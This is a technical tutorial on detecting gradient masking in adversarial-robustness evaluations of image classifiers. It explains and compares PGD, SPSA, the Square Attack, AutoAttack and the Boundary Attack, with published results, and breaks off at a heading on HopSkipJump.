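# Gradient-free and transfer attacks as a check against gradient masking

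## What gradient masking is and why attacks without gradients reveal it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, which may mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly after someone changes the pixels by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most have not held up. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the evaluations behind most proposed defences soon turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

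Gradient masking is a common way for an evaluation of adversarial robustness to go wrong. Standard attacks follow gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the model's output. Some defences spoil these gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The standard attacks then fail and the evaluator records a high score, but an attacker who searches in another way can still break the model. The usual check is to run attacks that need no gradients from the defended model.

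### Adversarial examples and the standard attack

The limit on the change is written ε (epsilon). For images, evaluators usually cap how much any single pixel may change, a measure known as the ℓ∞ norm. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common cap is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers have no reason to respect such a cap, but they keep it because it makes a claim precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

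For a given ε, the quantity of interest is the share of test images that the model would classify correctly whatever the attacker did within the limit. This is its robust accuracy. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, define it in effect as

robust accuracy(ε) = 1 − P( some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes the model misclassify x + δ )

where x is a test image and δ (delta) is the change added to it. The trouble lies in the word "some". Nobody can try every possible change to an image with thousands of pixels, so evaluators run an attack, count the images that survive, and report the count. An image survives if it has no adversarial example within the limit, or if it has one and the attack missed it. The reported figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and how far it sits above the truth depends on the attack.

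That attack has very often been projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard choice. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits them with popularising the very term robust accuracy, in the sense of accuracy under PGD. The attack needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

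xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the weights and ℓ the loss. The gradient ∇ₓℓ contains one slope per pixel. The attacker uses only the sign of each slope and moves that pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and the next step starts from the new image. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

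Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. For individual test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients, or networks whose gradients don't help an attacker increase the loss.

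PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker has access only to the model's outputs, or no access at all. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume the white-box case, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

### How a gradient goes bad

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the term gradient masking for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. Their simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar stored image. Its output changes in jumps, so PGD has no slope to follow. An attacker can still build adversarial examples on a smoothed version of the classifier, and these often fool the original. In general, a model masks its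 gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead an attacker to them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a critique of the CLEVER robustness score, also applies the term to gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest of sixteen brightness levels before the classifier receives the image. A change too small to cross a rounding threshold leaves the classifier's input the same, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. But the levels lie 17 brightness steps apart, and a change of eight steps is enough to carry nearly every pixel across one threshold. The classifier's output can therefore change a good deal within an eight-step limit. An attacker who makes finite changes and watches the output will notice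 this, even though the gradient is zero.

Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined networks trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. Such training can succeed either by making the network robust or by making its loss so sharply curved near each image that a single step no longer produces an effective attack. The second happened. One such network, an Inception v3 image classifier, misclassified 26.6% of images when attacked with a single step along its own gradient, but 36.3% when the same kind of step was computed on a different, undefended network.

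Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted how the loss changes as one moves away from an image along the gradient. For an undefended network, the loss rises quickly and stays high. For a defended network without masking, it rises much less. For a masked network, it rises sharply close to the image and then drops again, so an attacker who keeps moving in that direction ends up at a harmless input.

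Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned to defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They called the effect obfuscated gradients and sorted it into three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. Rounding and other non-differentiable operations produce them, and so does numerical instability.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at test time, either inside the network or in a random transformation of the input. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
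- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** tend to appear when a defence runs a network many times over, feeding each output back in as the next input. The whole then behaves like an extremely deep network, and its slopes shrink to nothing or blow up.

Attackers can work around each kind of gradient masking. For shattered gradients, they can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the model unchanged but replaces the problematic step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For randomized defenses, they can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. For vanishing or exploding gradients, they can rewrite the problem in different variables, chosen so that the gradients stay usable.

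Athalye and colleagues then tried these remedies on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but without formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partly, reducing it to 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples.

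The three kinds do not cover everything. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) traces masking to label smoothing, which trains a network on labels that are slightly less than certain and need not involve any of the three. The field also has not settled on one procedure for finding masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, found none that handles deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems together.

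### Why a weaker attacker should never win

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also run the model and read its scores or labels, so a white-box attacker can carry out any black-box attack by ignoring the gradients. The best white-box attack must therefore be at least as good as the best black-box attack.

Suppose an evaluator runs a white-box and a black-box attack, and the black-box attack fools the model on more images. Because a white-box attacker knows more, the white-box attack must have been weaker than it could have been, and the accuracy it produced is too high. Masking is the first cause to suspect, though a programming error or a badly chosen step size would produce the same result. Carlini and colleagues treat this outcome as strong evidence of masking. They advise checking what the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded have in common.

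The subset argument can reveal gradient masking but can't rule it out, so gradients may still be masked even when the gradient attack outperforms the other attacks.

In a recent case, Yadav and colleagues studied kernel machines, an older family of models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples, along with approximations that use a large set of random features to reduce computation. They checked PGD by also running SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the model's scores after small random changes to the input. The table gives accuracies for two of the approximate models, named after their similarity functions and tested on different sets of small greyscale images.

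| Model | No attack | PGD, ε = 8/255 | SPSA, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian random features (clothing) | 89.66% | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| Laplacian random features (Japanese characters) | 89.43% | 84.62% | 30.12% |

As the argument predicts, the attacker with gradients does somewhat more damage to the Gaussian model. The Laplacian model looks very robust under PGD, but its accuracy collapses under SPSA. The gap remains at a much larger limit of 55/255, where accuracy is 59.37% under PGD and 8.04% under SPSA, about what guessing among ten classes would give. This model's gradients are bad because of how it is built, not because anyone added a defence.

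### Five warning signs

The black-box comparison is one of five signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list:

1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack is strictly stronger, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** This is the subset argument.
3. **An attack with no limit on the change fails to reach 100% success.** Without a limit the attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can label that correctly for every class.
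4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.** The authors have in mind 100,000 or more random points within the limit.
5. **A larger ε does not bring more success.** Every change that a small limit allows, a larger one allows too.

Most of these are easy to test. Gomes tested several on published defences and found one that kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, 70% at twice that limit, and 4% with no limit. If the model were truly robust, its accuracy would have fallen more when the limit doubled and reached zero when the limit was removed. AutoAttack, a stronger fixed battery of attacks, reduced its accuracy to 39% at 8/255.

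The list has gaps, as its authors acknowledge. One of the networks Gomes trained on FGSM examples classified 71% of clean images correctly, 77% under an FGSM attack and 0% under PGD. The first sign, one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones, misses this case because PGD was the stronger attack. Yet the network had plainly learned to mask its gradient against single-step attacks. Gomes therefore adds another sign, a large gap between a reasonable one-step attack and any stronger attack. He also objects that such signs are mostly yes-or-no tests, while masking comes in degrees.

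### Obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, offer a quantity that does come in degrees. The true adversarial risk, R, is the model's average loss when every test input takes the worst form that ε allows. Nobody can compute R exactly. What an evaluator can compute is R(f), the average loss on the inputs that a particular attack f produces. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

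obscurity(f) = R − R(f)

If the loss counts mistakes, R is the true error rate under attack and R(f) is the measured one. High obscurity means the model has many adversarial examples that f fails to find.

Since R is unknown, so is the obscurity. But no attack can do more damage than the worst case, which means that R(g) ≤ R for any other attack g. It follows that

obscurity(f) ≥ R(g) − R(f)

and any attack g that does better than f gives a lower bound on how much f missed. It does not matter how g works.

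Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack and 800 after PGD. The evaluator reports 80% robust accuracy, a measured risk of 0.20. A score-based attack with the same ε leaves only 350 correct, for a risk of 0.65, so the model's obscurity to PGD is at least 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. Counting an image as correct only if it survives both attacks gives a slightly tighter bound. If PGD fooled 20 of the 350 images that survived the score-based attack, only 330 survive both, so the true risk is at least 0.67 and the obscurity at least 0.47. The true obscurity may be larger. If an exhaustive search would leave 250 images correct, it is 0.55, though an evaluator would have no way to know this.

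The same subtraction gives the Laplacian model above an obscurity to PGD of at least 54.5 percentage points. For the Gaussian model, it gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative.

Under this definition, collecting more test images does not help, because the error comes from the search and always makes R(f) too low. Obscurity is also relative to an attack, so it is broader than gradient masking. For example, of the five defences that Uesato and colleagues examined, the one with the largest gap, 75 points, had looked strong against images built on an undefended network, but ordinary PGD on the whole defended model broke it.

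### The ladder of access

Attacks without gradients differ in what the attacker can read from the target. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) grouped attacks by the information they use and noted how a defender might thwart each type without making the model more robust. The types can be ordered by how much access the attacker has to the target.

| Access to the target | Kind of attack | What can make it fail while adversarial examples remain |
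|---|---|---|
| Gradients and everything else | White-box, such as PGD | Non-differentiable steps, saturated units, randomness |
| Numerical scores for each class | Score-based | Randomness, scores cut off at a threshold, a flat loss around each input |
| The final label only | Decision-based | Randomness, too few queries |
| No queries at all | Transfer, built on another model (the surrogate) | Weaknesses that differ from the surrogate's |

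The less information an attack needs from the model, the fewer ways a defence has to disrupt it. A model that rounds its scores can accidentally stop a score-based attack, but it must output a label, so Brendel and colleagues argue for attacks that use only labels. Randomness can still disrupt these attacks, and Carlini and colleagues identify randomised models as the most common way to defeat gradient-free attacks.

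Carlini and colleagues estimate that a white-box attack on small colour images at 8/255 generally converges within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks often need orders of magnitude more queries, and over 100,000 for one attack is not unusual. A transfer attack avoids these queries because the attacker crafts the adversarial examples on a surrogate model. Its success then depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

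## Score-based checks with SPSA and the Square Attack

A score-based attack changes an image and uses the number that the classifier assigns to each class to tell whether the change helped.

Attackers use the scores in two ways. Some estimate a gradient from them and then proceed much as in PGD. Others ignore gradients, try random changes and keep the ones that help. In both cases they usually work with the margin:

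L(x) = s(x, y) − max{ s(x, k) : k ≠ y }

Here s(x, k) is the score of class k for image x, and y is the correct label. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when another class scores higher, so the attacker tries to lower it. Uesato and colleagues compute it from the raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities, because raw scores respond more evenly to changes in the image.

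### Estimating the gradient

The most direct method is finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two margins:

gᵢ ≈ [ L(x + c·eᵢ) − L(x − c·eᵢ) ] / 2c

Here gᵢ is the estimated slope for pixel value i, c is the size of the probe, and eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. Estimating each slope takes two queries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one attack step takes 6,144 queries. A step on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 301,000.

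Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, ran PGD with slopes of this kind, a method they call zero-order PGD. To save queries, they changed several values at once and divided the result among them. They grouped random pixels in fives on small images, while on larger images they first cut the image into 8-by-8-pixel squares and grouped those.

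Their target was a standard classifier with a small denoising network in front of it, which they trained for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. Every part of the model is differentiable, and nothing in the design suggests masking. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. One such model classified 91% of 500 images correctly without an attack and 88% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. Zero-order PGD, with ten steps and no extra restarts, cut its accuracy to 5%.

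SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, avoids the cost of probing pixels separately. It is a general optimisation method from 1992 that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw n random patterns v₁, …, vₙ. Each pattern has a +1 or a −1 for every pixel value, with equal chance.
2. For each pattern, query the model at xₜ + c·vⱼ and at xₜ − c·vⱼ, and compute gⱼ = vⱼ · [ L(xₜ + c·vⱼ) − L(xₜ − c·vⱼ) ] / 2c.
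3. Average the n estimates and move the image against the average: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · (1/n) Σ gⱼ ).

As in PGD, α is the step size and Π brings the image back within the limit ε.

SPSA can estimate the slope for each pixel value even though it changes all of them at once. If the margin is smooth, the difference between the two query results, divided by 2c, is roughly the sum of all the slopes, each multiplied by its own +1 or −1. Multiplying that sum by vᵢ gives the slope for pixel value i, because vᵢ · vᵢ = 1, plus every other slope multiplied by vᵢ · vₖ. Those products are +1 or −1 with equal chance, so averaging over many patterns mostly cancels the other slopes, leaving noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

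Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 patterns per step and up to 100 steps, and replaced the plain update with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value. Their algorithm as written uses 16,384 queries per step and up to 1.6 million per image, although many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. They chose these settings for reliability. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, SPSA cut accuracy below 5% after 2,048 queries, a third of the number needed for one step of pixel-by-pixel finite differences.

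Larger images need more. The table shows the accuracy that remained when they attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 100 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without an attack, the model classifies 75% of images correctly. The perturbation limit was 2/255, and each attack had up to 300 steps. NES (natural evolution strategies) resembles SPSA but draws its patterns from a bell curve, and ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) probes one pixel value at a time.

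| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES perform almost equally well, and Uesato and colleagues think the choice between such methods matters little. The number of estimates has a large effect. With 256 estimates per step, an undefended network still has 29% accuracy under attack.

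### Why a finite step can succeed where a gradient fails

A gradient describes what happens in an infinitesimally small neighbourhood of the image. A finite difference compares two points that are some distance apart.

The defence from the previous section rounds each pixel to one of sixteen levels, 17 brightness steps apart. Suppose the margin drops by 0.1 whenever a certain pixel crosses a threshold upwards and stays constant in between, so that its gradient is zero at every point. A probe that reaches eight steps in each direction compares points 16 steps apart. From 16 of every 17 starting positions, a threshold lies between those points and the estimated drop is 0.1/16 per step. From the remaining position, the estimate is zero. The average over all starting positions is 0.1/17 per step, which is the margin's overall slope. A probe of one step in each direction would also be right on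 average, but its estimate would be zero from 15 of every 17 positions.

Jagged surfaces cause a different problem. Suppose the margin falls steadily by 0.01 per brightness step, but with a ripple of amplitude 0.05 that repeats at every step. The slope of the ripple reaches about 0.31, thirty times the trend, so the sign of the gradient at a point is almost useless for choosing a direction. With a probe of eight steps each way, the ripple changes the estimated slope by at most 0.1/16, or about 0.006 per step. This is smaller than the trend, so the estimate has the correct sign.

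*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler example, in which a final layer added to any undefended network rounds its scores extremely finely. All gradients become zero or undefined, but finite differences still work because the rounding is much finer than the score changes a probe produces.

The estimated slope is still zero if the scores are constant everywhere the probe reaches. A very wide probe will find some change, but that change may come from regions outside ε, which the attacker cannot use.

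### Three defences that relied on bad gradients

The first case is JPEG compression. Its proponents reasoned that compressing an image before classifying it would remove an attacker's small changes. They tested this by building adversarial examples on the undefended network and passing them through the defence. Uesato and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with a limit of 2/255 and JPEG quality 75, and found 0% accuracy without the defence and 15% with it. When they ran SPSA on the whole model, including the compression, the 15% fell to 0%. The earlier test had used a transfer attack because PGD cannot backpropagate through the compression step, so its adversarial examples were never optimised against the defended model.

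The PixelDefend defence uses a generative model of natural images to search for a more probable image near the input, and classifies that instead. The search is a long optimisation, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through it. The strongest attack in the original evaluation was again a transfer attack, which left 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when Uesato and colleagues reproduced it. Running SPSA on the whole model left about 10%.

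They had enough compute to test only 100 images, so the 10% has a statistical uncertainty of about six points either way, which is small next to the 65-point drop. More seriously, every query requires running PixelDefend's own optimisation, which limited how hard they could search. An attack using more computation might well have found more adversarial examples, and they count the computation required as a form of obscurity in itself.

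The third defence, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction, they found plateaus and sudden jumps within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range. They also ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss swung up and down without reliably improving, and PGD found adversarial examples more or less by chance.

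The designers had tried transfer attacks, but no attack that queried the defended model for scores or labels. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient at each of 100 steps by averaging over 20,000 copies of the image with random noise, using a noise level equal to the perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for a plain network with the new activation function, and from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone normally provides real robustness at this limit, so the activation function had made the adversarially trained network less robust.

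It is unclear whether this attack was score-based or white-box. The text describes querying the model and estimating gradients from finite differences, but the printed formula averages the model's own gradients at the noisy points, which would make the attack white-box. The two methods agree on average on a smooth surface but differ on one with jumps, because the gradients at the noisy points include the slopes of the plateaus but not the jumps between them. The formula also divides by the noise level, which makes sense for finite differences but not for a plain average of gradients, so the formula may be a misprint. The defence fails either way, but only the finite-difference version would count as a score-based check.

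### Random search: the Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid estimating slopes at all. Their attack changes a square patch of the image at random, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the margin goes down. For a limit on each pixel, it runs like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
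2. Choose a square at a random position, with a side length that depends on how many queries the attack has used.
3. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to every pixel in the square. Then clip the result so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε or leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Query the model. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the old one.
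5. Stop when the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

The 2ε in the third step moves pixels from one edge of the allowed range to the other. Depending on the random draw, a pixel at −ε either jumps to +ε or lands at −3ε and is clipped back to −ε. Except for very dark or very bright pixels, every pixel differs from the original by exactly ε throughout the search. Successful attacks under this kind of limit usually have that form, so the search wastes no effort on smaller changes.

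The squares start large and shrink. The attacker sets the starting value of p, the fraction of the image that a square covers. For an image w pixels wide, the side of the square is √(p·w²), rounded to a whole number. In a 10,000-query attack, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. If p starts at 0.05 on a 224-pixel photograph, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and the last are 3. Shrinking the squares serves the same purpose as reducing the step size in a gradient attack.

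Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by noting that most image networks slide small filters across the image, and a compact patch completely fills more filter windows than the same number of scattered pixels. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 401 queries with scattered pixels of random sign, 153 with squares in which every pixel had its own random sign, and 73 with squares that had one sign per colour channel. Starting from stripes also helped, since starting from random noise instead raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

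The convergence proof for the Square Attack covers a variant in which each pixel in the square has its own sign, and it assumes a smooth loss and no limit on the size of the change. It guarantees only that the search approaches a point where the loss is locally flat, which may not be an adversarial example.

### How well the Square Attack works

On undefended ImageNet models the attack is fast. The table shows results for 1,000 images, with queries averaged over the successful attacks only.

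| Undefended model | Attack failed, ε = 0.05 | Average (median) queries | Attack failed, ε = 4/255 | Average (median) queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 (24) | 5.4% | 1,013 (391) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 (11) | 0.3% | 652 (213) |
| VGG | 0.0% | 31 (1) | 0.5% | 424 (115) |

A median of one query means that the initial stripes were enough to fool the VGG network on at least half the images. At the smaller limit of 4/255, where the changes are hard to see, the attack needed several times as many queries.

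When queries are limited, random search also does much better than gradient estimation. In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, Wang (2022) gave NES and the Square Attack 10,000 queries per image on three undefended ImageNet models. NES failed on 6.5% to 13.2% of images, and the Square Attack failed on at most 0.5%. The comparison is small, and NES did reduce accuracy to 0% for Uesato and colleagues, but with many more queries.

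The results on defended models matter more for detecting masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit network that had been adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. Their attack instead limited the ℓ2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. PGD is known to suffer from gradient masking in this setting. At an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, one run of PGD left 69.2% accuracy, ten restarts left 51.3%, and 100 restarts left 36.0%. A single run of the Square Attack, adapted to this norm and using 10,000 queries, left 2.4%.

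Not all other score-based attacks found this. Under the same conditions, Bandits, which estimates gradients, left 32.4%, SimBA left 75.8% and SignHunter left 94.9%. SignHunter did worst because it tries only the corners of a small box inside the allowed region. An evaluator who used only SignHunter as a gradient-free check would have concluded that PGD was working well.

The Square Attack also worked on logit squeezing, a defence that discourages large class scores during training. The digit model's accuracy was 70.6% after one run of PGD, 5.0% after 10,000 restarts, and 2.6% after one run of the Square Attack with a limit of 20,000 queries. Another defence, post-averaging, averages a network's outputs at points sampled around the image. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.4% under PGD and 15.8% under the Square Attack, and on ImageNet it was 76.1% and 0.4%.

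The model with a denoising network in front kept 88% accuracy under PGD but 1% under the Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues also found that both the Square Attack and zero-order PGD became much weaker when the model picked one of three networks at random for each query.

### The Square Attack inside AutoAttack

Many evaluators run the Square Attack without choosing to, because it is part of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built this package so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for every new defence. It contains four attacks with fixed settings:

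- **APGD with the cross-entropy loss.** APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and cross-entropy is the usual training loss. It has one run of 100 iterations.
- **APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.** This loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing. In AutoAttack it aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
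- **FAB**, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, also with nine target classes.
- **The Square Attack**, with one run of 5,000 queries and p = 0.8.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks in the package. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 models without random components and found lower accuracy than originally claimed on all but one. On 17 models, the Square Attack alone reduced accuracy below the claimed figure. These included all nine models for handwritten digits, on which it was also the strongest of the four attacks.

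The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four of the models, at a limit of 8/255 or almost exactly that.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
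| Level-set training | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

For adversarial training the Square Attack does somewhat less damage than the gradient attacks, as one would expect if the gradients are sound. For k-Winners-Take-All it does the most damage, while FAB finds nothing at all. (This is a larger network than the ones Tramèr and colleagues attacked.)

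The level-set model looks robust if one runs only APGD with cross-entropy, but its accuracy is more than 30 points lower under the Square Attack. APGD fails because the model's scores are so large that the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to 0. Croce and Hein found that dividing the scores by a constant is enough to make ordinary PGD effective. The Square Attack can also miss most of the inputs that a gradient attack breaks. In the last row, it leaves 71.43% accuracy after 5,000 queries on a model that a gradient attack reduces to 2.06%.

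AutoAttack's combined figure hides these differences, so an evaluator checking for masking needs the result of each attack. Boytsov and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier behind their denoising network. All the gradient attacks in AutoAttack together reduced its accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%, but adding the Square Attack reduced it to 41.0%. That second drop is the sign of masking. The true figure was lower still, because an attack that bypassed the denoising network reduced accuracy to 15.2%.

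Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a September 2021 update to AutoAttack that added automatic checks for models that the standard version may not suit. Boytsov and colleagues complain that the warning for randomised models is easy to miss, and that the version recommended for them contains only gradient attacks. Melis, Scionis and colleagues point out in *Less Is More?* that researchers have done little to establish what each of AutoAttack's components contributes.

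### Choosing the settings

**Query budget.** AutoAttack's default of 5,000 queries is reasonable for a first check but too few to rule out masking. When Croce and Hein ran the Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on the k-Winners-Take-All model, accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, measured on 500 images. Part of the reason may be that AutoAttack uses the schedule designed for 10,000 queries but stops halfway, so on a CIFAR-10 image the squares never get smaller than 4 pixels wide, whereas the full schedule goes down to 2. If computing time is short, it's better to cut images than queries, because the sampling error with 500 images is at most about four points either way, whereas the error from too few queries is unknown.

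SPSA has two step sizes, the width of the probe and the distance the image moves. The probe has to be wide enough to cross the plateaus or ripples that the defence creates, so several widths up to ε are worth trying. For the movement, a useful rule comes from APGD, which starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when fewer than three quarters of recent moves have improved the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. The step size that works best in ordinary PGD can also suggest whether gradients are masked. Croce and Hein found that ε/4 was best on average, but that 2ε worked best mainly on models with masked gradients. With steps that large, PGD behaves more like a random search.

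The Square Attack needs less tuning. On an undefended ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied p from 0.0125 to 0.4, and the attack always succeeded with fewer than 140 queries on average. Wang found small differences between schedules for shrinking the squares, and changing several squares at once only increased the number of queries.

**Restarts.** Both attacks are random, so a second run may succeed where the first failed, and an image should count as robust only if it survives every run. How much restarting helps depends on the model. On the digit network from the ℓ2 comparison, accuracy across ten single runs of the Square Attack with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.1 points under the pixel limit and 1.4 points under an ℓ2 limit of 2. For the hardest digit models, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. On one of them, this lowered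 accuracy to 92.58%, below the 93.33% reached by the best white-box attack.

An evaluator should plot the remaining accuracy and the average margin against the number of queries, because the query count alone does not show whether an attack has finished. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often stalls after a few iterations, so that hundreds more add nothing. If accuracy is still falling at the end, the budget was too small. In a Square Attack, the best margin can never go up, because the attack rejects every change that does not lower it, so the evaluator should look at the slope at the end of the curve. For PGD or SPSA, a loss that jumps around without a trend, as it did on k-Winners-Take-All, suggests that the steps are following noise.

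A flat curve is harder to interpret, since an ineffective attack also produces one. On ImageNet, ten steps of Boytsov and colleagues' zero-order PGD left an undefended vision transformer with 60% accuracy, although ordinary PGD had reduced it to 0%. With the denoising network in front, the same attack left 62%. Only the run on the undefended model shows that the 62% is not evidence for or against the defence.

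## Decision-based checks with the Boundary Attack and its successors

A score-based attack gets no search direction from constant scores, and Brendel and colleagues point out that many robust training methods make the scores constant around each image.

A decision-based attack uses only the model's predicted labels, which are also what robust accuracy is computed from. When the raw scores are reliable, a score-based attack needs fewer queries, because one score carries more information than one label. Labels are better evidence when the scores saturate, or when the defence takes a majority vote and has no natural score.

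### The Boundary Attack

Most attacks start at the original image and move away from it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, starts at an image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original:

1. Give every pixel a random brightness and query the model. If it still returns the original label, draw again. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label starts from a real image of that class.
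2. Take a sideways step. Add a little random noise, then rescale the result so that it is exactly as far from the original image as before. Query the model.
3. If the label is still wrong, move a small fraction of the way towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the model misclassifies it. Otherwise go back to the last image that it misclassified.
5. Adjust both step sizes and repeat from step 2, until the inward step has shrunk almost to zero.

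The adjustment relies on the fact that a smooth boundary between right and wrong labels looks flat up close, so a random step from a point on it has about an even chance of landing on either side. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps leave the input misclassified, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. If half or more do, it lengthens them. The attack also lengthens or shortens the inward step according to how often that step succeeds.

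Brendel and colleagues measure the result by the size of the change:

score = medianᵢ ( ‖ηᵢ‖₂² / N )

Here ηᵢ is the change that the attack made to image i, and N is the number of pixel values. The score is the median, across images, of the mean squared change per pixel value. On an undefended ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The gradient attacks DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner scored 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the Boundary Attack did about as well using only labels. The Boundary Attack took 1.2 million queries per image on average, while Carlini–Wagner took 16,000 queries and 16,000 gradient computations. The starting point mattered little in ten runs on one image, which ended at two different solutions about equally close to the original.

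### HopSkipJump

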